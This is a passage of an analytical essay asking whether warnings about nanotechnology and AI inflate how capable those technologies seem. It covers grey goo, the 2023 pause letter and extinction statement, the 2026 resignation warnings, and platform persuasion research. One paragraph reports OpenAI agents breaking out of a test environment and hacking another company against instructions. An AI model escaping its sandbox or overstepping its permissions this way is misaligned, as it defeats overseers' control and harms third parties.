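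The article argued that politicians were really paying for Drexler's vision. On 20 November 2003, eleven days before Drexler and Smalley's letters appeared, Representative Michael Burgess spoke in the House of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Self-replication made grey goo conceivable, yet Burgess presented it as an attraction. As the sociology of expectations would predict, the money came before anyone had shown that the idea worked. One speech doesn't show what motivated Congress as a whole, and Burgess may have been thinking only of the benefits Drexler promised.

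Drexler's own project fared badly under the act. An earlier version of the bill ordered a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. The final version instead ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Chemists had already achieved self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them. The New Atlantis therefore thought the study was now useless for deciding whether Drexler was right.

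Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the accusation as a fantasy about a "devious cabal". But another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get the study removed.

The act also committed the government to studying nanotechnology's ethical, legal and social effects, and its effects on education and work. The New Atlantis predicted that universities would soon employ nanoethicists who made their living by pointing out dangers.

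### Drexler gives up grey goo

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing did not need free-floating robots that copy themselves. Simple robot arms fixed inside a larger factory would be more practical. According to the Institute of Physics release, an arm pulled out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The factory could not consume its surroundings, because it would need a supply of purified materials. A runaway replicator remained possible under the laws of physics, but someone would have to build it on purpose, and that would be difficult.

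The paper gave up the grey goo accident but not the claimed capabilities of molecular manufacturing. Phoenix thought a more serious danger was that people would use the technology to make powerful weapons in unprecedented quantities, which could lead to an arms race or a war. Readers could stop worrying about grey goo but had no less reason to believe in the factories, which, if anything, sounded easier to build than the robots. Researchers can therefore drop a catastrophe story without becoming more modest about their field's powers.

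Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that he had raised the danger because he feared people would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the risks. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave the risks out. But he regretted choosing such a catchy name, and thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also wished he had described the desktop factory sooner, so that people would have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

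Drexler believed the phrase "grey goo" had damaged his cause. Researchers in unrelated fields now called their work nanotechnology, and their efforts to distance themselves from it had led to what he called "false scientific denials" of his original ideas. In July 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, concluded that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators.

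### Did the warnings promote the technology?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best case that they did, as part of a wider complaint about how people discuss future technology. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a trick of argument in which someone begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. One of his examples, which he attributes to the organisation where Phoenix worked, is that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. By the end of the sentence, the listener has forgotten the "if" and is thinking about economic policy instead of asking whether the machines would work.

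Nordmann thinks opponents of a technology make the same mistake. Someone who argues at length that a future technology would be a moral outrage already treats it as coming, and so lends it credibility. This is very close to the definition of criti-hype that Vinsel gave fourteen years later. Nordmann contrasts this mistake with the response to climate change, where people first satisfied themselves that the warming was real and then looked for ways to slow it down, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

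He also thinks that ethical concern is scarce and that scholars were wasting it by writing about machines that would read thoughts. Meanwhile, doctors were already using brain electrodes to treat tremors and depression, with disturbing effects on patients' moods.

*Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) describes how quickly nanoethics grew. In 2003, three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that ethics was falling behind the science, and that only closing the gap would prevent a moratorium on nanomaterials. Six years later there were at least ten books, more than 100 papers and reports, and a journal called NanoEthics, which had published Nordmann's critique. Nordmann and Rip say that scholars were now oversupplying a market for nanoethics with speculation. They also say that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to ask for ethical study,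 because it made the technology look powerful.

This is good evidence that worrying about a remote technology can support academic careers, as Doctorow later said of AI's critics. It is weaker evidence that the worrying promoted nanotechnology, because Nordmann analyses arguments and doesn't measure whether they made anyone believe more in assemblers. Most of his examples are also hopes, such as immortality, and hopes may have different effects from threats. Some of the scholars he criticizes reasonably argued that a remote possibility deserves thought if it would be disruptive enough. Nordmann and Rip reply that this takes time from more urgent problems, which is true but doesn't settle how much time a small chance of disaster deserves.

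The field's leaders did not treat the warnings as good publicity. Baum reports that Smalley thought speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. In the passage Drexler quotes against him, Smalley urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from it. In his last letter, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." The letter described a talk he had given to about 700 school students near Houston. He had read the 30 best of the essays they wrote beforehand. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

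Foresight concluded that Smalley denied the technology was possible because he feared for the government programme that funded his research. But Foresight was a party to the dispute, and Smalley may simply have believed his chemical arguments. Either way, he wanted the public to think this form of nanotechnology was impossible so that they would keep funding the rest. A company that advertises by warning of catastrophe would instead want the public to think the dangerous technology was possible.

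Drexler used danger as an argument for funding. He told Smalley that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies "imperative", and that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. He said many people had found this argument persuasive. Yet none of the federal money went directly to molecular manufacturing, so if the warnings did help attract funding for nanotechnology, that money went to Drexler's opponents.

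The companies may have enjoyed the glamour of Drexler's vision while lobbying against any official test of it. Nordmann and Rip also allow that worries about the most futuristic ideas can reflect badly on all current work in the field, which was Smalley's fear. They add that one purpose of nanoethics research was to build trust and anticipate objections. So some of the research that they say made nanotechnology look powerful was done because people feared the public would turn against it.

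### What the public thought

Surveys from the period suggest that Smalley worried too much about the public. In 2004 Michael Cobb, Jane Macoubrie and a colleague at North Carolina State University surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,536 American adults by telephone. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) reports which of five risks respondents thought it was most important to avoid.

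| Risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy through tiny surveillance devices | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Particles building up in the human body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and job loss | 14% |
| Uncontrolled spread of self-replicating robots | 12% |

People had to pick one risk, so some who put privacy first may also have feared grey goo. Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, was nevertheless delighted with the result. She said nanotechnology promoters had criticized the institute for mentioning bad uses, and that the public was handling a balanced discussion well.

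In *Nanotechnology and the Public*, Flagg (2005) reviewed 20 studies for a network of science museums. In Cobb and Macoubrie's survey, about four in ten people thought the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh the risks, and another four in ten thought they would be equal. Only 8% had read or talked about *Prey*, and doing so made no significant difference to how they weighed the risks against the benefits. In a separate national survey of 706 adults, 16% agreed that nanotechnology might lead to the uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots.

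Fewer than half of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain had heard of nanotechnology. In a British poll reported in Times Higher Education's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile* (2004), only 19% could offer any definition of it, and 68% of those expected it to make things better. The Houston students had written on the theme "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and Smalley read only the best essays, so these students probably knew far more about Drexler's ideas than most adults did.

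Cobb also built an experiment into the 2004 survey and reported it in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005). Everyone heard a definition of nanotechnology, and some people then heard extra information about its risks or its benefits. According to Flagg, this information changed attitudes by about 10% at most. People who heard about risks judged nanotechnology to be riskier, but still didn't think the risks outweighed the benefits. Cobb found that describing benefits affected attitudes only somewhat less than describing risks did.

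Trust was more fragile. Flagg reports that about half of the respondents had little trust in business leaders to protect people from the risks, as did about three quarters of those who heard about risks other than health risks. These results would give a company some reason to keep quiet about danger, even if the public kept supporting the technology.

A later national survey by NC State and Arizona State University, about nanotechnology for medicine and for enhancing the human body, complicates this. When people learned about the risks as well as the benefits, support rose among those who had already heard of nanotechnology and fell slightly among those who hadn't. The rise fits the idea that warnings advertise a technology, although people may also just trust a speaker who admits to drawbacks.

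The audience claim is about how capable people think a technology is, but the reported results of these experiments concern feelings, risks, benefits, trust and support. A warning could make someone more afraid of nanotechnology without changing how capable they think it is. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,850 people and found that feelings largely drove their views of the risks. If so, answers about risk may be weak evidence of what people thought the machines could do.

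### What carries over to AI

Companies do not always welcome catastrophe stories about their technology, since the NanoBusiness Alliance lobbied to keep Drexler's version out of the law. Such stories do not always frighten funders away either, since Congress increased the budget soon after Joy's essay and Crichton's novel. But the case cannot show whether the warnings raised the budget, lowered it or made no difference, because we cannot observe what Congress would have spent without them.

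Nanotechnology companies also differed from AI companies in what they sold. A warning that self-replicating nanomachines might consume the biosphere gave customers no more reason to want a sunscreen made with nanoparticles. AI customers, however, may want the same skills that make a model dangerous, so AI companies might profit from the kind of warning that nanotechnology companies were right to fear. Testing whether people respond that way requires experiments that use warnings about AI.

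The histories of the two technologies differ even more. In 2007 Nordmann listed machine intelligence, along with molecular manufacturing, among the futures he considered remote. He criticized Nick Bostrom for writing that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption" and concluding that people should therefore take the possibility of such machines seriously. Nineteen years later, no one has built a molecular assembler, but AI models can find and exploit serious software flaws.

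Nordmann was complaining about the evidence available in 2007, and later progress does not show that he should have accepted Bostrom's argument then. But two predictions that looked equally incredible to a careful critic have turned out very differently, so the failure of one is a poor reason to dismiss the other. Claims about what AI can do now can also be tested directly by giving a system the task, whereas Drexler could support his claims about assemblers only with calculations and comparisons to biology.

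## How AI ethics scholars read extinction warnings as capability claims

In spring 2023, two public statements spread fear of dangerous AI to a mass audience. Scholars of AI ethics, many of whom study harms that AI already causes, replied that the statements exaggerated what AI could do. Critics made the same charge in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. By then, columnists and media scholars were making it too.

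### The pause letter and the extinction sentence

The first statement was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, a researcher known for his doubts about language models.

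Most of the alarming passages are questions about the future, such as whether people should develop minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But one sentence is about the AI of 2023: "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Its footnote cites OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper about GPT-4 from Microsoft's research division. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Microsoft had announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI that January. The signatories therefore took their account of GPT-4 from the company that made it and that company's business partner. If those companies exaggerated, the sentence is an example of what Vinsel meant by criticism that feeds on hype.

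The second statement, in May, was a single 22-word sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. It gives no date or probability and doesn't describe what AI could do in 2023, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributes the danger to "advanced, future AI systems". But the statement presupposes a risk of extinction, and the comparison with nuclear war suggests that the risk is not tiny. Signatories had to believe that AI might one day be able to kill everyone, but they could also have thought GPT-4 had little ability.

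The charge of feeding on hype therefore fits the letter much better than the sentence. But signing the letter did not require believing that superintelligence was imminent. Marcus, who signed it, told the US Senate in May 2023, less than two months after it came out, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was not that close, "despite all of the media hype".

### The scholars' replies in 2023

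The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, in its first footnote. A stochastic parrot is a program that pieces together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Within days, four of the paper's authors, including Timnit Gebru, rejected the letter on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded.

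Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as ways of telling synthetic media from real media. But they made the inflation claim, objecting that phrases like "powerful digital minds" inflate the capabilities of automated systems. They also made a version of the audience claim, that such language deceives people into thinking a sentient being is behind the text and lures them into trusting whatever ChatGPT produces. They based this second claim on their own earlier paper and had no data on what readers of the letter had come to believe.

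The belief they describe is also somewhat different from a belief about capability. Someone can think that a chatbot has feelings but is very bad at arithmetic, or that it has no inner life but could design a virus.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, came closer to the implication claim. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she complained that the letter promoted its backers' view of AI by "treating a lot of questionable ideas as a given". The phrase "digital minds" is a good example, because anyone who debates how to control digital minds has already accepted that they exist.

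The sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and the linguist Emily Bender made the most detailed claim that the warnings inflate AI's abilities. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they wrote that language models do not understand text and cannot reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give stock answers to any question. They also attacked the two documents in the pause letter's footnote. OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data but would not reveal the data, so nobody outside the company could check. Hanna and Bender called this junk science and complained that "AI doomers" were citing it.

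Hanna and Bender were right that outsiders could not check the claim. But they also stated flatly that the ability was missing, which a lack of good evidence does not show. That position has become much harder to hold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, so the model can't have copied it from a published report. Bender has not changed her view of the warnings. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that they were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

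Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, mocked the one-sentence May statement as tech leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute, where she was also chief adviser. The statement doesn't mention a product, so Whittaker must have been judging it by who signed it. That is reasonable for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, but less so for the professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, who also signed it and had no AI to sell.

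Whittaker also made an inflation claim, which The Living Library reprinted from MIT Technology Review. She said there was no more evidence of existential risk from AI in 2023 than in 1950. She supported this only by remarking that ghost stories are contagious and that people enjoy being afraid. In another interview that June, she questioned the signatories' good faith because some of the people asking for a pause had the power to switch off the data centres.

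Critics disagreed about whether the signatories were sincere. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight, but told the magazine that most of them meant well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the statement as a "coming out" for people who had worried in private. If he is right, their earlier silence makes it less likely that the warning was an advertisement.

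### Habermas and the test of honest communication

Westerstrand and colleagues (2024) then examined the warnings more systematically, using the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between speech that aims at mutual understanding and speech that aims at getting something out of the listener. Speech of the first kind has to pass three tests.

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the roof is about to collapse. The homeowner can ask whether the roof is really failing (truth), whether the roofer believes it is (truthfulness), and whether what the roofer proposes is proper by the standards they share (rightness). If the warning fails any one of these tests, the homeowner can reject it as a manoeuvre. That inference seems hasty, because a roofer who is honestly mistaken would fail the test of truth without trying to manipulate anyone.

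Westerstrand and colleagues applied the tests to what they call the Existential Threat Argument, the claim that an AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. Their examples include the pause letter, remarks by Altman, and British government speeches and policies. They concluded that the argument fails all three tests, though they note that they did not analyse every public argument about existential threats.

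Their case against its truth is philosophical. They argue that the matter of the brain alone cannot explain intelligence and consciousness, just as the movements of atoms could not explain the 2008 financial crisis. So they think engineers who expect to build a mind by copying the brain's physical workings are confused. But the danger depends on what a machine does, not on whether it has a mind, as with Seymour's thermostat. People have often built machines that do a job without first explaining how humans do it. New Lines Magazine made a similar point when it told worried readers that a chatbot is no more conscious than a phone's autocorrect, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot is dangerous either.

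Westerstrand and colleagues also accept one route to catastrophe, writing that AI would be an existential risk if people put it in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Their inflation claim therefore applies only to machines that are dangerous because of their own intelligence.

On truthfulness, Westerstrand and colleagues mostly cite incentives. Altman warned about AGI while leading a company whose mission is to build it, and OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law while publicly calling for regulation. Musk signed the pause letter and seems to have been investing in his own AI company at the time. These are good reasons for suspicion, but Westerstrand and colleagues admit that they cannot know what the speakers really think, that some are probably sincere, and that only limited conclusions follow. Their closing verdict that the argument lacks truthfulness is stronger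 than these admissions allow.

Some AI ethics scholars object to extinction warnings for reasons that have little to do with AI's capability. They object that the warnings rest on Western ideas of individual freedom and on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, while the benefits of AI go mainly to rich countries.

The paper is weak evidence for the implication claim because it defines its subject as arguments that say superhuman AI is possible, so it was bound to find that these arguments presuppose it. The definition leaves out warnings about misuse and accidents, and the paper gives no count of how many real warnings fit it.

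One of their examples does involve an audience. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted the May sentence to the UN General Assembly and described it as an "expert consensus". That was an exaggeration, since many experts disagreed with it, but the sentence had clearly reached the British government. Dowden, however, quoted it as a reason to take the danger seriously. Nobody can tell from his speech whether the sentence had made him think more highly of AI or he already did. His government had been planning since 2021 to make Britain "a global AI superpower".

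### Deep hype and its nine uncertainties

Belsunces Gonçalves read a similar set of public statements to explain why deep hype, with its distant and vague promises, outlasts ordinary hype. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promises about AGI are uncertain in so many ways that no single failure can refute them.

The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI means, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. AGI can be loosely defined. OpenAI calls it a technology that will benefit all of humanity, but OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also defined it as a system that earns at least $100 billion in profit.

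Belsunces Gonçalves classes extinction warnings under human survival and treats them as "sociotechnical fictions", imagined things that people take for technical knowledge because scientists and engineers describe them. For example, a killer robot in a laboratory's risk report can sound like a finding, even though readers would recognize it as invented if they met it in a novel. On this account, promises of abundance and threats of extinction both make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable. The paper calls the imagined threats "wishful worries", a term Sharma used for fears about emotion-reading software.

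This combines an implication claim with an inflation claim, and the inflation claim depends on the paper's premise that AGI is not technically feasible. Belsunces Gonçalves supports the premise by citing researchers who think current methods cannot produce AGI, but also cites others who think language models have already achieved it. If the second group is right, what the paper calls a "fiction" accurately describes existing technology.

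The theory is also hard to test. Promises and threats both count as deep hype, as do forecasts that AGI is close and forecasts that it is far away, so it is hard to think of a statement about AGI by an industry leader that would count against the theory. Some of the paper's own examples don't fit the definition, because they give dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and people will soon be able to see whether it has.

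The paper does not explain how it chose its statements, except to note that ChatGPT helped find some of the material. It also dates the pause letter to six days after the Senate hearing at which Altman and Marcus spoke, but the letter came out almost two months before the hearing. The mistake matters a little because the paper presents the hearing and the letter as the triggers of a wave of frightening news coverage.

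Westerstrand and colleagues and Belsunces Gonçalves both state that talk about extinction steers money and policy towards AGI. The theories they cite make this plausible, but neither paper measures listeners' beliefs before and after a warning. Better examples would not fix this, because close reading can establish what a warning says and assumes, but not what its audience comes to believe.

### The argument after Coxon's resignation

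Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger's estimate followed, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable".

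Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) also names Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher who announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. The 2026 warnings are much more specific about timing than those of 2023.

| Warning | What might happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilisation | No date |
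| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Extinction | No date |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI "could kill us all" | The end of the decade |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction, with a probability above 10% | Within a decade |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "The very near term" |

Because the dates are so close, critics have a better case for reading these warnings as claims about present capability than they had for the May sentence. Christiano's warning is probably the most informative, because he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. His alarm is therefore at least partly a response to something new.

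Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that others had been giving similar warnings for years.

The critics who responded agreed that the warnings made AI sound powerful but disagreed about almost everything else. Seymour's first reaction, on X, was the harshest. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, quotes him as writing that the risk was "100 percent bullshit" and that the industry had been playing a "PR game" for more than a decade. In his own Jacobin article a few days later, Seymour did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. The warnings could be both PR and sincere if promoters started the story and their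 employees came to believe it.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks something close to this happened. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry drew on old stories about intelligent machines to present its leaders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that these leaders now seem to believe the myth. His main complaint is that journalists assumed the people building the technology knew best and didn't ask where their claims came from. This is a fair criticism of the coverage but a weak argument about AI, since people can get a true belief from a self-serving source. Hinton also doesn't fit Ball's account easily, because he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

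Seymour also explains how a warning might help a company without advertising anything to customers. If AI is going to be dangerous whoever builds it, then conscientious people had better build it first, so the danger becomes their reason to continue. On this account, the warning is aimed mainly at employees, donors and governments, and it could persuade them even if they learned nothing new about what the product could do.

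Serazio allows that the danger may be real and does not claim that warnings inflate AI's capabilities. If Coxon's alarm is accurate, Serazio is describing a true statement that is also profitable for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are each considering a stock market flotation worth a trillion dollars. Hanna and Bender do rely on the claim that warnings inflate capabilities. According to Phillips, their 2025 book *The AI Con* presents existential risk as a scam and AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete.

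Some critics of the extinction story accept other large risks from AI. Newport dismisses superintelligence but thinks chasing it is harmful. He regards that harm as avoidable because many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to enlarge. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI clearly risks several kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them, and that private companies should not have such power over the future.

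Phillips, writing from the left like Seymour, defends the warnings. He grants that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing, including grey goo and the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. But he points out that the story of the boy who cried wolf ends with a real wolf. As evidence that this danger might be real, he cites a swarm of OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment that summer and hacked another company, despite instructions not to go online. An observed event like this is better evidence about capability than the wording of a warning. It is also evidence about propensity, since the agents disobeyed their instructions.

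### Is a warning of extinction a good way to sell?

Critics face the objection that warning of danger is an odd way to sell anything, and Seymour himself concedes that it "seems a strange publicity gambit". Some people who heard the September warnings took them as a confession. Newport wrote that employees of an American company were claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction and had said they had no interest in stopping. Days before Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A company trying to attract investors would not normally want to encourage such legislation.

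The industry's advertisements are different from the warnings. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the commercials he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. He thinks companies have to make AI feel like a natural part of people's lives because it is deeply unpopular. This fits badly with the idea that fear sells AI to the public. Fear could still sell AI to investors, who may be looking for something bigger than help with everyday tasks.

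Not all AI companies joined in the warnings. No leader of Meta signed the May statement, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, called the fear of AI "preposterously ridiculous". Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, dismissed the debate as "an absurd use of our time". Both companies were selling or developing the same kind of technology as OpenAI, so if the warnings were good advertising, they passed up an easy way to promote themselves. In posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Coxon added that many executives tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. His account supports Hendrycks's, but it is one former employee's description of conversations that outsiders can't check.

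A second reply, from Swoboda and colleagues, is that industries usually play down the dangers of their products. Belsunces Gonçalves cites the scientific doubt manufactured by tobacco companies and opponents of climate policy to show that uncertainty can serve an industry. But that doubt made a danger look smaller, while extinction warnings make one look larger, so the precedent is at least as useful to the executives' defenders as to their critics. It would support the critics only if the warnings delayed regulation, as the manufactured doubt did. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* makes roughly that charge when it says the threat of an AI apocalypse is "used to misdirect both opposition and regulation".

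Defenders such as Krueger also point out that the warnings are older than the products. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. The dates Seymour and Whittaker give also predate the chatbots, since one describes a PR game that has run for more than a decade and the other a ghost story from 1950, before there was an industry. Krueger thinks the executives issue warnings because they are desperate. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, he said they believe they are a few years from building something that scares them and want somebody else to defuse the race, but generally do not expect that to happen. This would answer Whittaker's question about why they don't switch off the data centres, because a company that stopped alone would expect its rivals to continue.

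Fear of human extinction from AI helped justify founding OpenAI when the company had no product and needed money and researchers. Seymour cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which documents how Musk, an early investor, kept repeating that climate change would not kill everyone but that AI could make humanity extinct. This fear was one of the reasons people funded the product's development.

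## The same charge against critics of present-day AI harms

Vinsel coined the word criti-hype with critics of technology already in use in mind. The charge is easier to check against them than against people who warn of extinction, because anyone can test a product that exists. Critics have accepted claims that online platforms can steer people's minds, that software can read emotions and predict crimes, and that AI can take over most jobs. There is now evidence about each of these claims.

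### Whether platforms can steer minds

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, coined the term surveillance capitalism for a business in which companies record what people do, use the records to predict what they will do next, and sell the predictions. In the Harvard Gazette interview *High tech is watching you* (2019), she said that competition had pushed companies beyond prediction, and that they were learning to "tune, herd, and condition our behavior" with cues people do not notice, taking away their free will. The New York Times published her essay *You Are Now Remotely Controlled* the next year.

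Cory Doctorow replied in 2020 with a short book, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, which made the same objection as Vinsel's later essay. Doctorow argued that critics like Zuboff rightly assume that most of what big technology companies say about themselves is false, but make an exception when Google and Facebook tell advertisers they can make people buy things. He compared the power Zuboff describes to a mind-control ray from a 1950s comic book. Huge advertising revenues don't prove that the companies have this power, because advertisers may be deluded or have nowhere else to go.

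On his account, the companies mostly find people for advertisers. Firms that sell nappies have long advertised near maternity wards, and Facebook lets them reach anyone who has been reading about babies. Political campaigns can find sympathisers in the same way. In *Zuck's Empire of Oily Rags*, a 2018 magazine column, Doctorow said that people were confusing automated targeting with automated persuasion. A campaign that finds racists and gets them to the polls may win a close election without changing anyone's mind.

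Doctorow later applied Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to Barack Obama, who had blamed "the algorithm" for the spread of conspiracy theories. Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* (2022) cites an experiment in which Facebook tried to get 61 million users to vote and persuaded 280,000, or 0.46% (Doctorow makes it 0.39%). That is about five people in a precinct of 1,100 voters. He wrongly says that margins this small do not decide American elections; 537 votes in Florida decided the presidency in 2000. But Facebook encouraged people to vote without telling them whom to vote for.

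A large experiment on political advertising mostly supports Doctorow. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2026) covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The researchers removed all political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. This had no detectable effect on people's knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. For opinions of Donald Trump, the results rule out an effect larger than 0.024 standard deviations, which is tiny.

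For some Facebook users, the experiment removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using the campaigns' own data about individuals, which is the kind of targeting that worries people most. Again, no effect was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The ads also fit Doctorow's account. Campaigns showed them mainly to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ads that people saw asked for donations.

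The experiment is a limited test of Zuboff's argument. It covered the last weeks of a heavily reported election, when few people were still undecided. It did not study shopping or change the algorithm that ranks ordinary posts, which Obama had blamed. An ad can also be worth buying even if its effect is small. A Cato Institute brief on the study estimates that $1,000 of extra spending gained a party at most 30 net votes, which may have been a reasonable return.

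Other experiments have tested whether knowing more about people makes it easier to persuade them. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes work by David Rand and colleagues in which choosing an ad by one trait, such as party, could make it 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Adding more traits, such as age and moral values, did not help further. Rand concluded that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

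Tailoring political messages with AI has not yet been shown to make them much more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for individual readers. Tailored messages shifted opinion by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* describes a test with live ads on Meta's platforms, where tailoring did not significantly increase engagement.

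Cambridge Analytica, the firm notorious for using Facebook data in the 2016 US election, claimed to target people by personality. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on this method in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*. Across 41 studies, they found that people's digital traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality. Once they allowed for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of guessing someone's personality and writing to suit it was close to zero.

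However, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads matched to personality worked better, and warned that AI could turn this into a "manipulation machine". Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) reviewed 53 experiments and found that personalised advertising generally works better than generic advertising.

Tracking people is also worth money to advertisers. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) studied more than 70,000 businesses that advertise with Meta. They estimated that without data on what people do elsewhere online, the median cost of winning a new customer would rise by 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. Two of the researchers worked for Meta at the time. Businesses would gladly pay to avoid that increase, but saving them about $12 per customer does not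 mean Meta can override people's free will.

A critic could describe this modest capability accurately and still object to many harms that don't require mind control. Zuboff said in the same Harvard Gazette interview that breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea were secretly sending data to health insurers, who could use it to justify paying less. Doctorow mentioned in his 2018 column that Cambodia's government used Facebook to identify dissidents, whom it then arrested and tortured.

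Doctorow prefers to focus on monopoly. In a summary of his book on Boing Boing, he points out that Apple alone decides which apps an iPhone can run, so the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected people's privacy. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted both diagnoses, writing "I think it's both" in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Schneier on Security, 2020).

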